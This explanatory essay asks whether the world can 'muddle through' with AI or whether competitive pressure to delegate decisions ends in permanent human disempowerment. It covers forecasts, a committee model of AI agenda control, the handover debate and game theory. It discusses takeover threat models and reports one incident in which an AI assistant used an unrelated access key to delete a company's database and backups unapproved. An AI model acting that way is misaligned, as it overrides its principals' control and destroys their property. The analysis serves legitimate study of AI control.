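# Muddling through with AI, and whether competition to delegate decisions ends in human disempowerment

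## What the muddling-through forecast says, and the reply to it

Muddling through is the outcome in which AI changes a great deal, people patch problems as they come up, and civilization remains recognizable, without reaching utopia or catastrophe. Forecasters who assign probabilities to a range of AI futures tend to put half or more of the total on outcomes like this. The main objection to taking comfort from these forecasts is that companies and states that let AI systems make their decisions may outcompete those that keep people in charge. People could then lose control of a world that still looks like ordinary life with better machines, without any disaster occurring. The underlying dispute is whether a civilization can keep correcting its mistakes while handing over more and more of the decisions it uses to correct them.

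### From inflation policy to AI

The American political scientist Charles Lindblom gave "muddling through" its technical sense in *The Science of "Muddling" Through* (1959). He imagined an administrator setting policy on inflation, who might list every value at stake in order of importance (full employment, reasonable business profit, the protection of small savings, the prevention of a stock market crash) and then rate every possible policy by how much of these it would secure. Lindblom thought this rational-comprehensive or "root" method workable only for very simple problems, since nobody can systematically compare so many values at once. Most officials instead muddle through, using what he called successive limited comparisons, or the "branch" method. The University of Utah's *"Muddling Through"?* contrasts the two methods. An official using the root method settles the objectives before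 analysing policies, while one using the branch method does both together, and finds out how much unemployment to accept in exchange for stable savings only by comparing actual policies.

Muddling through doesn't require anyone to foresee where a long series of small steps will lead. But whoever takes a bad step must be able to recognize that it was bad and still be able to take another step.

When people say that the world will muddle through with AI, they apply an idea about one office to a whole civilization. On this view, nobody plans the transition. Firms try things, some of them go wrong, and courts and legislatures respond. One commenter on the essay *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* defends the approach by asking the reader to imagine someone in 1712 who sees the first industrial steam engines and wants the technology to go well. That person might guess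 at mills, ships and trains but could not foresee all the later consequences, and trying to plan the whole path in advance could make things harder. The same commenter concedes that muddling through guarantees nothing and would hesitate even to call a good outcome likely. "Muddling through" can therefore mean either advice about how to proceed under ignorance, which is close to Lindblom's, or a prediction that the result will be tolerable, and the advice could be sound even if the prediction were false.

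### Five worlds

Forecasting sites have adopted a set of five scenarios from *Five Worlds of AI* (2023), by the theoretical computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak. They modelled the set on a 1995 paper by Russell Impagliazzo, which sorted the possible answers to a central problem in the theory of computation into five whimsically named worlds. The AI scenarios depend on two questions. The first is whether AI progress stalls, and if it does, there is only one scenario. If it doesn't, the second question is whether civilization recognizably continues, and each answer has a good version and a bad one.

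In AI-Fizzle, progress stalls fairly soon, perhaps because further gains require so much more data and computation that people remain more reliable and energy-efficient for most jobs. AI still matters but disappoints, as nuclear power has. In Futurama, AI brings a revolution on the scale of the industrial one, but no larger. It does much of the work of human experts at a small fraction of the cost, and people get used to this and keep using AI systems as tools. AI-Dystopia has the same technology but turns out badly. Governments and corporations extend their surveillance, jobs vanish while a tiny elite grows rich, and rulers no longer depend on subordinates who might refuse an order.

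The remaining two worlds assume an AI that no longer needs data or hardware from humans and improves itself at an ever-increasing pace, making it in effect a new species. In Singularia this species treats people as a benevolent god would. In Paperclipalypse it is hostile or indifferent, and humanity goes extinct. The name alludes to a stock example of a machine whose only goal is to make more paperclips. AI-Fizzle, Futurama and AI-Dystopia are the middle outcomes, since none is a utopia or ends civilization. These outcomes vary widely, so a person who expects a middle outcome may be expecting something quite grim.

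Aaronson and Barak declined to assign probabilities. They meant the worlds as extreme cases and allowed that the real future might be a mixture, or might fit none of them. They also noted that some people could describe a future as Futurama while others would call it AI-Dystopia. One of Impagliazzo's worlds has always been the true one, because they correspond to mathematical conjectures, but which AI world people live in depends partly on what they do. Humanity could also move from one AI world to another over time, so a probability for Futurama applies to a particular date.

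### What forecasters have put on them

The typology's inventors did not assign probabilities to the five worlds, but users of the forecasting platform Metaculus have. The platform, which pools its users' predictions, opened *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) in January of that year and will settle the question in 2050. By mid-2025, 230 people had answered, and their pooled forecast gave the three middle outcomes a combined probability of about 64 percent. AI-Dystopia accounted for close to two fifths of that.

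Later forecasts changed only a little. With 245 forecasters, Metaculus showed three leading answers: Futurama at 30.6 percent, AI-Dystopia at 24.4 and Singularia at 19. The other two worlds share the remaining 26 percent, and neither can exceed 19, so AI-Fizzle must be between 7 and 19 percent and the middle outcomes together between 62 and 74. Another Metaculus reading with the same number of forecasters had Futurama at 29.9 percent and AI-Dystopia at 26.3, which implies nearly the same range.

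Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction site, have bet on the same five worlds in two markets. In *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?*, they rate Singularia the most likely and extinction unlikely. In *Which AI future will we get?*, they rate extinction more than four times as likely as in the first market.

| World | Metaculus, mid-2025 | Manifold, *Which Scott Aaronson AI world* | Manifold, *Which AI future* |
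|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | 11.8% | 10% | 6% |
| Futurama | 27.1% | 36% | 36% |
| AI-Dystopia | 24.7% | 9% | 9% |
| Singularia | 20% | 38% | 19% |
| Paperclipalypse | 16.5% | 7% | 30% |
| Middle outcomes together | 63.6% | 55% | 51% |
| Year of settlement | 2050 | 2150 | 2150 |

Neither market's price for any single world deserves much trust. Both markets close in 2150, too late for anyone now trading to collect, and *Which AI future will we get?* is, according to its creator, as much an opinion poll as a prediction market. Its prices on Manifold have therefore swung widely. AI-Dystopia stood at 31 percent and AI-Fizzle at 5 percent when 44 people had traded. By 51 traders the figures were 9 and 20 percent, and by 69 AI-Fizzle had fallen back to 6 percent. In the rival market, also on Manifold, Futurama rose from 30 percent with 73 traders to 36 percent with 77.

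Despite these swings, the three middle outcomes together stayed between 50 and 55 percent in every reading of either market. This could reflect a stable belief that civilization will muddle through, but the figures are weak evidence for one. A person with no opinion who divided 100 percent evenly among five named options would give the middle three 60 percent, and the Metaculus and Manifold totals fall within ten points of that on either side. The same people might well have produced different totals if the list had split utopia into three kinds and combined the middle outcomes.

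An earlier forecast does not have this defect, because its author chose the categories. In 2023 the forecaster Peter Wildeford gave 73 percent to a world in 2100 that looks broadly like the present, in the way that 2023 looked broadly like 1946. This category allows for a lot of change but excludes explosive growth (he mentioned a world economy growing by more than 30 percent a year) and any existential disaster. He divided the remaining 27 percent among five other outcomes: 9 percent for a world under the control of a rogue AI, 4 percent for a dictatorship built with AI, 5 percent for a really great future, 6 percent for a future that is good for humans but involves some other moral disaster, and 3 percent for human extinction from any cause. He called these estimates very tentative.

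The closest thing to a 2026 update covers how much AI will change the world, but not in what direction. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. In April and May 2026 it asked them where AI will rank by 2040 on a ten-point scale of technological importance devised by the statistician Nate Silver. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts gave an average probability of 35 percent to level 8, a technology of the century such as electricity, 24 percent to level 9, comparable to agriculture, and 11 percent to level 10, comparable to the rise of humans. That leaves 30 percent for anything smaller. If level 8 and below corresponds to AI-Fizzle, Futurama and AI-Dystopia, the experts gave those scenarios a combined probability of about 65 percent, close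 to the Metaculus total. The levels match the scenarios only loosely, since AI at level 8 or level 9 could either govern people or obey them.

The panel's answers on harm fit the muddling-through forecast better than anything else in these surveys, because they suggest serious accidents that civilization survives. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert saw a 62 percent chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, the median expert's estimate was 1 percent if AI progresses slowly and 5 percent if it progresses rapidly.

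### Why expect the middle

The main reason economists give is slow adoption. Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* describes a survey in which economists put the chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 at 61 percent but forecast economic growth barely above recent trends. In their written explanations, they pointed to the lag between an invention and its spread. Even assuming rapid progress, the median economist expected growth of 3.5 percent a year by 2050, below the roughly 4 percent of the postwar American boom. AI experts expected 5.3 percent.

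Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, a list of probabilities by the blogger Scott Alexander, estimates how long this lag will last. Alexander defines a diffusion gap as the time between AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs and AI that does half of them, and gives it an even chance of lasting less than ten years. The personal computer took about twenty years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being present in them, and regulation could make the gap for AI much longer. But Alexander's median for the step from AI that can do most knowledge work to AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses is only four years. If that is right, offices will still be installing the old systems when much stronger ones exist, and slow adoption will give people more time but won't determine how the process ends.

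A technology can spread slowly because people are slow to take it up, or because a bottleneck stops it from improving. Alexander mentions a shortage of computing power around 2028, the scarcity of training data at the top of the human range, and the possibility that many people need to tinker with each level of technology before the next comes within reach. The case for bottlenecks has weakened, and AI-Fizzle is harder to believe in than it was in 2023. The panel's experts and superforecasters both raised their estimates of AI's importance between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. They also forecast the length of software task that the best AI completes with 80 percent success, as measured by the research group METR. The baseline in April was an hour and a half, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on May 8,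 with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Futurama can happen without such a bottleneck, as long as the world absorbs the AI that arrives.

The forecast also relies on correction, which is Lindblom's own contribution. Many of the ways AI might go badly wrong would first go wrong on a smaller scale, and people would react. Some of the institute's forecasters doubted that a catastrophe would ever reach a tenth of humanity because they expected warning events to lead to protective rules before then. The median expert gave even odds that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The US government did something close to this on June 12, 2026, within days of the survey's end, when it suspended foreign nationals' access to two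 of Anthropic's models. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this because the models were already out. Some writers go further and treat AI as a normal technology that existing institutions can govern like others before it.

Some people doubt that a lasting middle outcome is plausible. Dickens (2026) argues in *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That* that only two futures are plausible: either AI progress slows, because it hits a wall or because civilization decides to stop, or superintelligence makes the world radically strange. A commenter on Manifold similarly objected to the price of Futurama because that outcome did not look like a stable equilibrium, since everyone would have to stop pushing toward superintelligence for it to last. Both objections treat the middle outcome as a stage on the way to something else, and both depend on how capable AI becomes. The reply about control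 depends on this much less, if at all, because it starts from how organizations behave when AI is merely good enough to trust with a decision.

### Agents and existential risk

An AI agent is a system that receives a goal and works toward it over many steps, such as searching, writing code, sending messages or spending money, without waiting for a person to approve each one. An agent that negotiates with a supplier and places the order makes the decision itself, whereas a program that only drafts a letter to the supplier leaves the decision to whoever reads the draft. Delegation here means letting an AI system make a decision that a person used to make, whether or not someone reviews it afterwards. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes current systems as already operating with high autonomy, and projects more autonomy by 2030 even if progress slows.

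An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of some other permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have become. The definition includes other losses because they can share the feature that sets extinction apart from lesser disasters, which is that humanity can never recover. A plague that killed a third of humanity would be horrific, but the survivors' descendants could still rebuild, whereas extinction would leave nobody to do so. If people permanently lost control over the economy, the state and their own future, no later generation could put right whatever had gone wrong, even though billions might be alive and comfortable. A loss of control that people could reverse after thirty years would be bad, but it would not be an existential catastrophe.

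One might object that losing control need not be bad. In Singularia, for example, people live under the care of machines they do not command. But these people are fortunate and have no way to make sure they stay so. If the care lapsed, or had been subtly wrong from the start, they could do nothing about it. People with different values disagree about whether a permanently kind guardianship should count as a catastrophe, but it is harder to dispute that it is an irreversible gamble.

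Forecasters often treat the two kinds of existential catastrophe together. The research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers for the probability that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and half of them answered 5 percent or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes that result because of how the question was framed. According to Globaia's *How It Could Go*, the median had doubled by the next survey, run in December 2024. It adds that people who quote a "p(doom)" are answering at least four different questions, from whether AI will kill everyone to whether things will go very badly. Forecasters who separate the outcomes give substantial weight to survival without control. Wildeford thought a world ruled by a rogue AI nine times as likely as one in which it has killed everybody. Alexander gives a 20 percent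 chance that the first AIs humanity could no longer stop would want to eliminate it. If they do not eliminate it, Alexander gives a further 30 percent chance that human potential is permanently curtailed in some other way, including by dictatorship or war. The precision of all these figures is spurious. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who has offered 10 to 20 percent, as saying that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess.

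### The reply

The reply to the muddling-through forecast has five premises. (1) In many settings, an organization that delegates decisions to AI does better than one that reserves them for people, because the AI decides faster, more cheaply or, eventually, with better judgment. (2) Its rivals must then delegate too or lose ground, so the practice spreads even among those who would prefer to avoid it. (3) As it spreads, people keep nominal control, the formal right to decide or overrule, but gradually lose effective control, the practical ability to understand, change and reverse what the systems decide. (4) At some point the loss becomes permanent and extends to humanity as a whole, because those who want to take the decisions back no longer can. (5) Forecasters who assign their probability to middle outcomes have not counted this loss, because a world on this path still looks to them like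 a recognizable continuation of civilization. If all five premises hold, some of the probability now assigned to muddling through should be assigned to existential catastrophe.

The argument doesn't require a hostile machine, because people give control away for reasons that are good from each person's position. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that the systems of its day could not cause humanity to lose control, but this argument doesn't depend on AI being able to seize it. The argument also applies to AI that does what its users want, since a system that serves its owner perfectly gives the owner's competitors even more reason to buy one.

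The reply also applies to the hope that people can keep correcting mistakes as they go. People tend to correct visible failures. If an agent crashes a power grid, there will be an inquiry and probably a statute. But no one will step in when an agent runs the grid better than the engineers did, so the grid will come to rely on more agents and eventually fewer engineers. Lindblom's administrator can reverse a bad step because the administrator still has the authority to do so. Without that authority, even small steps are no longer safe, because the administrator can't reverse them.

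*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* makes a more drastic version of the argument. It grants its opponents that AI improves smoothly and is somewhat kind, that defences against runaway systems work, and that Earth begins as a protected zone. It still concludes that muddling through is not safe without perfect safeguards. It argues that digital minds are easy to copy and modify, and that some lineages will want to expand and will end up with more of the resources, so over many generations selection favours the lineages that take the most. Because these generations pass at machine speed, the author guesses that most biological humans die, or die out, within 10 to 80 years. The author admits to a great deal of uncertainty and accepts one way out, which is that the AIs that still care about anything of value might form a dominant coalition early enough to stop the selection.

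The five-premise argument relies on the same mechanism as that essay, competition that rewards whoever gives up the most, but needs far weaker assumptions. It doesn't require deaths or expansion into space, and it can begin with firms and ministries that exist now. However, this makes each premise an ordinary empirical claim that can be doubted. Delegation may bring no advantage where customers or courts insist on a responsible person, and rivals sometimes agree on limits. Even if people gradually lose control, they may win it back, as they have won back powers from kings and monopolies. The result would then be a long and unpleasant period of muddling through, rather than an existential catastrophe. Many forecasters may also have already had something like this in mind when they put a quarter of their probability on AI-Dystopia. In that case, the danger would be real, but the forecast would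 need less revision than the reply suggests.

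## When delegation becomes loss of control

People often delegate decisions to doctors, accountants and train drivers, and they usually gain by it because they get results they could not have produced themselves. If all delegation counted as loss of control, humanity would have lost control long before it built computers. The reply to the muddling-through forecast therefore needs a definition of loss of control that separates delegation people can reverse from delegation they can't.

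Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation does not amount to permanent disempowerment while people keep effective decision rights, ways of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. On this view, who makes a decision matters less than whether people still control the arrangement for making it. A shipping company that lets an AI system choose every route has delegated many decisions, but it loses control of its routing only when its managers can no longer notice that the routes have become bad, can no longer change how the system chooses them, or could switch to another method only at a cost that would ruin the company.

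The managers' formal right to do these things is nominal control, and it can outlast their ability to do them. Suppose any manager may overrule the system, but the last employee who knew how to plan a route has retired and the managers approve several thousand routes a day. The rule is unchanged, but the managers can no longer use it effectively. Effective control can also exist without a formal right. Dockworkers who have no say in running a port can close it by stopping work, as long as the port needs them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, think much of ordinary people's influence is of this kind, so they expect it to shrink as machines replace human labour.

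Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish two degrees of economic disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people keep a lot of wealth, for instance from shares or government payments, but have less and less say in economic decisions. If people's income starts out equal to the whole economy and then triples while the economy grows three-hundredfold, they become three times as rich, but their spending directs only one percent of economic activity. Under absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich, because AI systems outbid them for land and energy or because markets stop maintaining the supply chains they depend on. Kulveit and colleagues consider even relative disempowerment an enormous loss of human potential, since people could no longer direct resources toward their own goals.

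People could still control a machine economy while earning only one percent of its income, provided they kept control of a government that answers to voters. Such a government can tax and regulate firms far richer than any voter. Relative disempowerment therefore becomes loss of control only if people also lose control of the government. Absolute disempowerment is much stronger evidence that this has happened, because people who still controlled the government would be very unlikely to let themselves starve.

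A loss of control can also be brief. In April 2026 an AI assistant at the company PocketOS ran into a login error, found an access key in an unrelated file, and deleted the company's main database and every backup in nine seconds. Nobody had approved any of it. But the company eventually got its database back, according to The Washington Stand's *When the Machine Decides* (2026), a commentary from a Christian advocacy group. A loss is permanent when there is no longer a realistic way to restore control. Other losses vary in severity, since reversing a decision may take a weekend or cause a recession.

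Humanity has lost control over a matter when no group of people could, in practice, find out that AI systems are deciding it badly and replace the arrangement. If only a few people could do so, the result is power concentration.

### Counting who can decide

This definition gives no way to measure how close a society is to losing control. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose one in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. Alvin Moon is a mathematician and Benjamin Boudreaux a policy researcher at RAND, an American research organization. They study collective human agency, which The Washington Stand summarizes as humanity's capacity to make consequential choices about shared resources, institutions and the social environment. They build on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into a decision.

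The central concept is the decisive coalition, a set of members who get their way on a choice whenever they all agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. In a legislature of 100 that passes laws by simple majority, any 51 members form a minimal decisive coalition, while a coalition of 60 is decisive but not minimal. A decisive coalition can have just one member, who is customarily called a dictator, as in *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016), a paper on combining what several agents believe.

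Moon and Boudreaux would track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how many members the minimal ones have, and who those members are. They describe three ways AI can change these. Human disenfranchisement removes people from decision-making roles. AI enfranchisement gives AI systems a share in the power to decide. AI agenda control lets AI systems shape which options reach the people who vote. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three, because people do not notice the absence of an option they never heard of.

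At the end of the process, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Boudreaux doubts that people could escape this state. AI systems would have to decide to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing the systems from so many institutions would be complex and expensive.

### A committee of five

A town committee has five members, A, B, C, D and E, and adopts a proposal when a majority votes for it. The members can form 31 groups, counting single members and the full committee, and 16 of these are decisive because they contain at least three people. The ten groups of exactly three are minimal. Each member belongs to six of those ten, so all five have the same power.

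AI could enter the committee's work in four ways, each starting from the original five members. In the first, software takes over the casework that D and E handled, and the town abolishes their seats, so a proposal needs only two votes out of three. In the second, the town keeps all five people and adds an AI system, X, as a sixth voting member, so a proposal needs four votes. In the third, X has no vote but chooses which proposals come before the committee, so a proposal passes only if X puts it forward and three people support it. The fourth is an extreme form of the third. The law requires a budget by midnight, X has written the only draft, and the committee must adopt it.

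| Committee | Minimal coalitions that can adopt a proposal | Number | Size | People only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | ABC, ABD, ABE, ACD, ACE, ADE, BCD, BCE, BDE, CDE | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| D and E lose their seats | AB, AC, BC | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| X gains a vote | ABCD, ABCE, ABDE, ACDE, BCDE, ABCX, ABDX, ABEX, ACDX, ACEX, ADEX, BCDX, BCEX, BDEX, CDEX | 15 | 4 | 5 |
| X selects the proposals | ABCX, ABDX, ABEX, ACDX, ACEX, ADEX, BCDX, BCEX, BDEX, CDEX | 10 | 4 | 0 |
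| X supplies the only option | X | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The minimal coalitions shrink when people lose their seats and grow when X gains one, so a change in size is a useful warning only if we know its cause. Control can also shift through a change in the coalitions' composition while their size and number stay the same, and a report of only size and number would miss this. If X and a second AI system, Y, replace D and E, there are again ten minimal coalitions of three, but ABC is the only one made up entirely of people.

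Adding AI members one at a time shows how a series of harmless steps can lead to loss of control. With four AI members beside the five people, the people can still adopt a proposal by themselves if all five agree. With a fifth AI member, they no longer can, because a proposal needs six votes out of ten. With a sixth, the AI members can adopt proposals without any human votes.

Controlling the agenda makes X the only participant the committee can't do without, though it looks milder than the case above because X never votes. X belongs to all ten minimal coalitions, while each person belongs to only six. The people can still reject what X proposes, but they can't get anything it leaves out.

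X may not need to leave anything out. Suppose the town can afford only one of a clinic, a school and a park. A and B rank the clinic first, then the school, then the park. C and D rank the school first, then the park, then the clinic. E ranks the park first, then the clinic, then the school. In pairwise votes, the clinic beats the school by three to two, the school beats the park by four to one, and the park beats the clinic by three to two. If the members vote honestly on each pair, whoever sets the order of the votes can get any of the three results. To get the clinic, X holds the vote between school and park first, then puts the winner, the school, against the clinic. To get the park, X starts with clinic against school, then puts the winner, the clinic, against the park.

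If every decision reached the committee as the midnight budget did, the committee would be in Moon and Boudreaux's end state, even though five people would still meet, vote and sign the minutes. An absolute ruler is also a single minimal coalition, so whether machines have taken over in the end state depends on who is in the coalition.

The committee also decides its own rules, and these decisions matter more than the ordinary ones. Suppose six AI members outvote the five people on every ordinary proposal, but only the people may vote on whether the AI members keep their seats. If the people can tell when things are going badly and could do the work themselves, they keep effective control despite having delegated almost everything. If the AI members can also vote on the rules, the people can no longer remove them.

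### Hard cases

A pilot who turns on the autopilot delegates thousands of small decisions but keeps control, because the pilot can easily take them back. That control depends on still being able to fly, and The Washington Stand notes that pilots who rely exclusively on autopilot lose the manual proficiency to step in when it fails. Delegation could therefore become loss of control without any change in the cockpit's equipment or rules. Airlines could reverse this loss by retraining pilots, as long as there were still instructors.

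A legislature can control an independent central bank by rewriting its mandate, even though the government usually can't overrule the bank's decisions on interest rates. People can control an arrangement without a veto over each decision made under it. Governments give up the veto here on purpose, because lenders put more trust in a promise of low inflation that ministers can't break before an election. Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* says that AI decisions in a democracy must remain under identifiable human authority and be transparent enough for people to contest them. A well-run central bank already meets that condition. An AI system that set interest rates could meet it too, provided that legislators could still find economists able to recognize a bad policy and run a different one.

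An index fund buys shares by a fixed rule, so its investors don't pick companies, but they can sell whenever the market is open and have effective control of their own money. Investors as a group have less control. The fund relies on other people to work out what companies are worth, and if everyone bought index funds, nobody would be doing that work. Everyone could still sell, but they would have few good alternatives. Each person's right to opt out doesn't give people collective control if the alternative has declined because too few of them used it.

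A constitutional monarch who signs whatever ministers present has little more than nominal control. Formally, no law passes without the monarch's signature, so counting the coalitions that could pass a law under the written rules would make the monarch look very powerful. Moon and Boudreaux's metrics have to start from what people could actually bring about, or they will measure nominal control. When the monarch lost control, ministers and their voters gained it, so humanity as a whole did not lose it. But if ministers signed whatever an AI system drafted, and voters had no other draft to ask for, everyone would have little more than nominal control, as the monarch does.

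The most difficult case is a trusted AI adviser whose advice the user always takes, because the record looks the same whether or not the user is in control. Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the system's authority is. But an override rate of zero could mean either that a minister checked every recommendation and found it sound, or that the minister stopped reading months ago, as people who review automated decisions tend to do. One could tell these apart by slipping in a few bad recommendations, much as airport managers send fake weapons through the scanners. This test works only while somebody can recognize bad advice. Once the adviser is far better at the job than any person, the planted errors that people can catch no longer resemble the errors that matter. Boudreaux sets out ideas before asking a model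 anything, out of worry about accepting whatever it offers.

### If the machine decides better

If the adviser really is that good, the user may have lost nothing by delegating. People are often selfish, tired or wrong. A patient whose AI doctor gets every diagnosis right has more say over the rest of their life than one who insists on a worse doctor. Rejecting better decisions also harms people, and in medicine or road safety we could count how many. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an essay in which Scott Alexander takes this argument about as far as it goes. He writes that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, it would be better to let it choose its own direction and humanity's.

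In what Teslo calls handover, humanity would deliberately cede control of its future to an AI and live much as people do in Singularia. Teslo doubts that anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent enough, and can't see where most of humanity would get to consent. Even if someone could show that an AI was benevolent enough, the problem of consent would remain.

In November 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies began to argue about this in public. Axios reported on November 25 that some Anthropic employees associated with its chief executive, Dario Amodei, believe humans will and should safely hand over authority to superintelligent AI. Anthropic disputed this, according to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, saying that Amodei has consistently championed human supervision and that it trains Claude to preserve human control. Amodei called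 the suggestion of wanting people to surrender their free will "absurd". NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes his reasoning at length. Amodei wrote that defenders of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. He argued that even if they were right, self-determination would not be worth trading for efficiency, and that the same holds for government by AI.

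Amodei distinguished governing society from completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and had mixed views on how far AI should take over tasks. The distinction is hard to maintain because so much of governing consists of tasks. In the midnight budget example, the committee lost control to a system that only wrote a draft.

Critics also doubted that the denial matched Amodei's record. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* quotes his February remark about life-critical cases, "we really want to turn it over", and cites his late-2024 prediction that AI systems would be leaders giving orders to humans. Neither is conclusive, since the remark may refer only to handing over tasks, and he could have made the prediction without wanting it to come true. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't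 believe him*, nevertheless thinks that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* makes a different objection, that a truly democratic process would begin with the question of whether to build such AI at all.

Amodei's rivals also argued for human control. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on November 22 that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that curing cancer but losing all agency and control over the future would be "a terrible sales pitch". In Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Altman adds that preventing a gradual handover means dealing with competitive pressure and with both accidental and deliberate transfers of control. Amodei replied, without naming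 anyone, that some chief executives repeat that AI should be just a tool but do nothing different in their products. Nobody in the exchange publicly defended handing over the government of society, and they disagreed mostly about whose opposition to it could be trusted.

Dean Ball, who is head of strategic futures at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, makes a more considered case for keeping control in any event. In *These Parchment Barriers*, he holds that no amount of discovery or growth is worth the loss of individual autonomy in the long run. In a lecture at Harvard in October, he defended what he called human chauvinism, the view that people built civilization and it should remain a human conversation even if AI systems join it. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the "Human Chauvinism" Trap of AI* shares the conclusion but finds no account of virtue or value to explain why human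 primacy is worth having. That complaint is fair, since it isn't obvious that having built civilization entitles people's descendants to keep running it even if they do so badly.

In a New York Times column on handing control of the world to AI, Ezra Klein imagines that Americans can press a button that makes China the unrivalled leader in technology and wealth, so far ahead that Americans can barely follow what is happening. In return, Americans become richer than ever, with new medicines and cheap energy, but they never get control back. Many people would hesitate to press the button, which suggests that they value control for its own sake, though some may simply doubt that the riches would keep coming.

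That doubt settles much of the dispute, even for someone who cares only about how well people live. An AI system that does what the people it serves want will hand a decision back when they ask for it. Letting it decide while they can still take decisions back is ordinary delegation, and the argument from better decisions supports a great deal of that. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) models a deployed AI system as a social choice function, a rule that turns many people's preferences into one outcome. People could steer such a system together without supervising each decision. Giving up the ability to take decisions back is harder to justify. It is the irreversible gamble of Singularia, and if Boudreaux is right that agency is the capacity that lets people pursue every other value they care about, it puts all of those values at risk.

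Keeping the ability to take back control has drawbacks. People have to maintain skills they seldom use, and a tyrant could take control from a system that was treating everyone well. Someone who fully trusted the AI and was afraid enough of other people might reasonably give up that ability. But this would take far more confidence than letting the AI run a hospital, a decision people could later reverse.

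Alexander imagines humanity examining one AI and deciding to trust it, but under competition each firm buys a system that serves that firm. Parekh (2026), in *AI: 'Handoverism'*, would rather have billions of AI systems working for eight billion people than one or two in charge. That would avoid a single ruler but leave the competition in place. Ball's Harvard lecture, which OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus* adapts, describes a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than any rival that relies on people. If human involvement only slows such a company down, its managers have a strong incentive to give those systems control, whatever they think of handover.

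## When rivalry makes handing over decisions pay

The managers in Ball's example give up control because keeping it would put them at a disadvantage to any rival that gave it up. The strength of this pressure depends on how much unreviewed mistakes cost and who pays for them. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when the pressure leaves a firm no sensible alternative to delegating and when it disappears.

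### Two insurers

Suppose two insurers use AI systems to settle claims, and each employs people to review every decision before it goes out. If both keep their reviewers, each earns 3 million a year. An insurer that drops review saves the salaries and pays claims within minutes. If only one does this, it takes customers from the other and earns 4 million, while the other earns 1 million. If both do it, neither gains customers, and a price war leaves each with 2 million.

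| | Rival keeps review | Rival drops review |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer keeps review | Insurer 3, rival 3 | Insurer 1, rival 4 |
| Insurer drops review | Insurer 4, rival 1 | Insurer 2, rival 2 |

An insurer that drops review earns 4 instead of 3 if its rival keeps review, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival drops it too. Dropping review is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it earns more whatever the rival does. Both insurers drop it and earn 2, although each would have earned 3 if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The result depends only on the order of the four payoffs, so anyone who claims that an industry is in this position has to establish that order. People often dispute it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), for example, rejects the usual payoff matrix for a race to build human-level AI, arguing that its supporters may overestimate the prize and that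 racing makes opponents more likely to race.

The insurers' lost profit needn't worry anyone else. Firms that cut prices face the same dilemma, and the public usually welcomes it because customers gain what the firms lose. Competitive delegation is harmful only if the review that both firms abandoned protected something, such as a policyholder's chance of getting a person to correct a wrong decision, or the insurer's ability to notice when its system goes wrong.

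### When mistakes are expensive

Now suppose that unreviewed AI makes costly mistakes, so that an insurer earns 2.5 instead of 4 if it is the only one to drop review. If its rival keeps review, the insurer now does better by keeping it too, earning 3 rather than 2.5. But if the rival drops review, the insurer still earns 2 by dropping it too and only 1 by keeping it. Both keeping review and both dropping it are therefore stable outcomes.

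An insurer's choice therefore depends on what it expects its rival to do. If p is the probability that the rival drops review, keeping review earns 3 − 2p on average and dropping it earns 2.5 − 0.5p, so keeping review is better as long as p is below one third. A public promise to keep review would be worthless in the original dilemma, but it might be enough in this game, because a firm that believes its rival's promise earns more by keeping review too.

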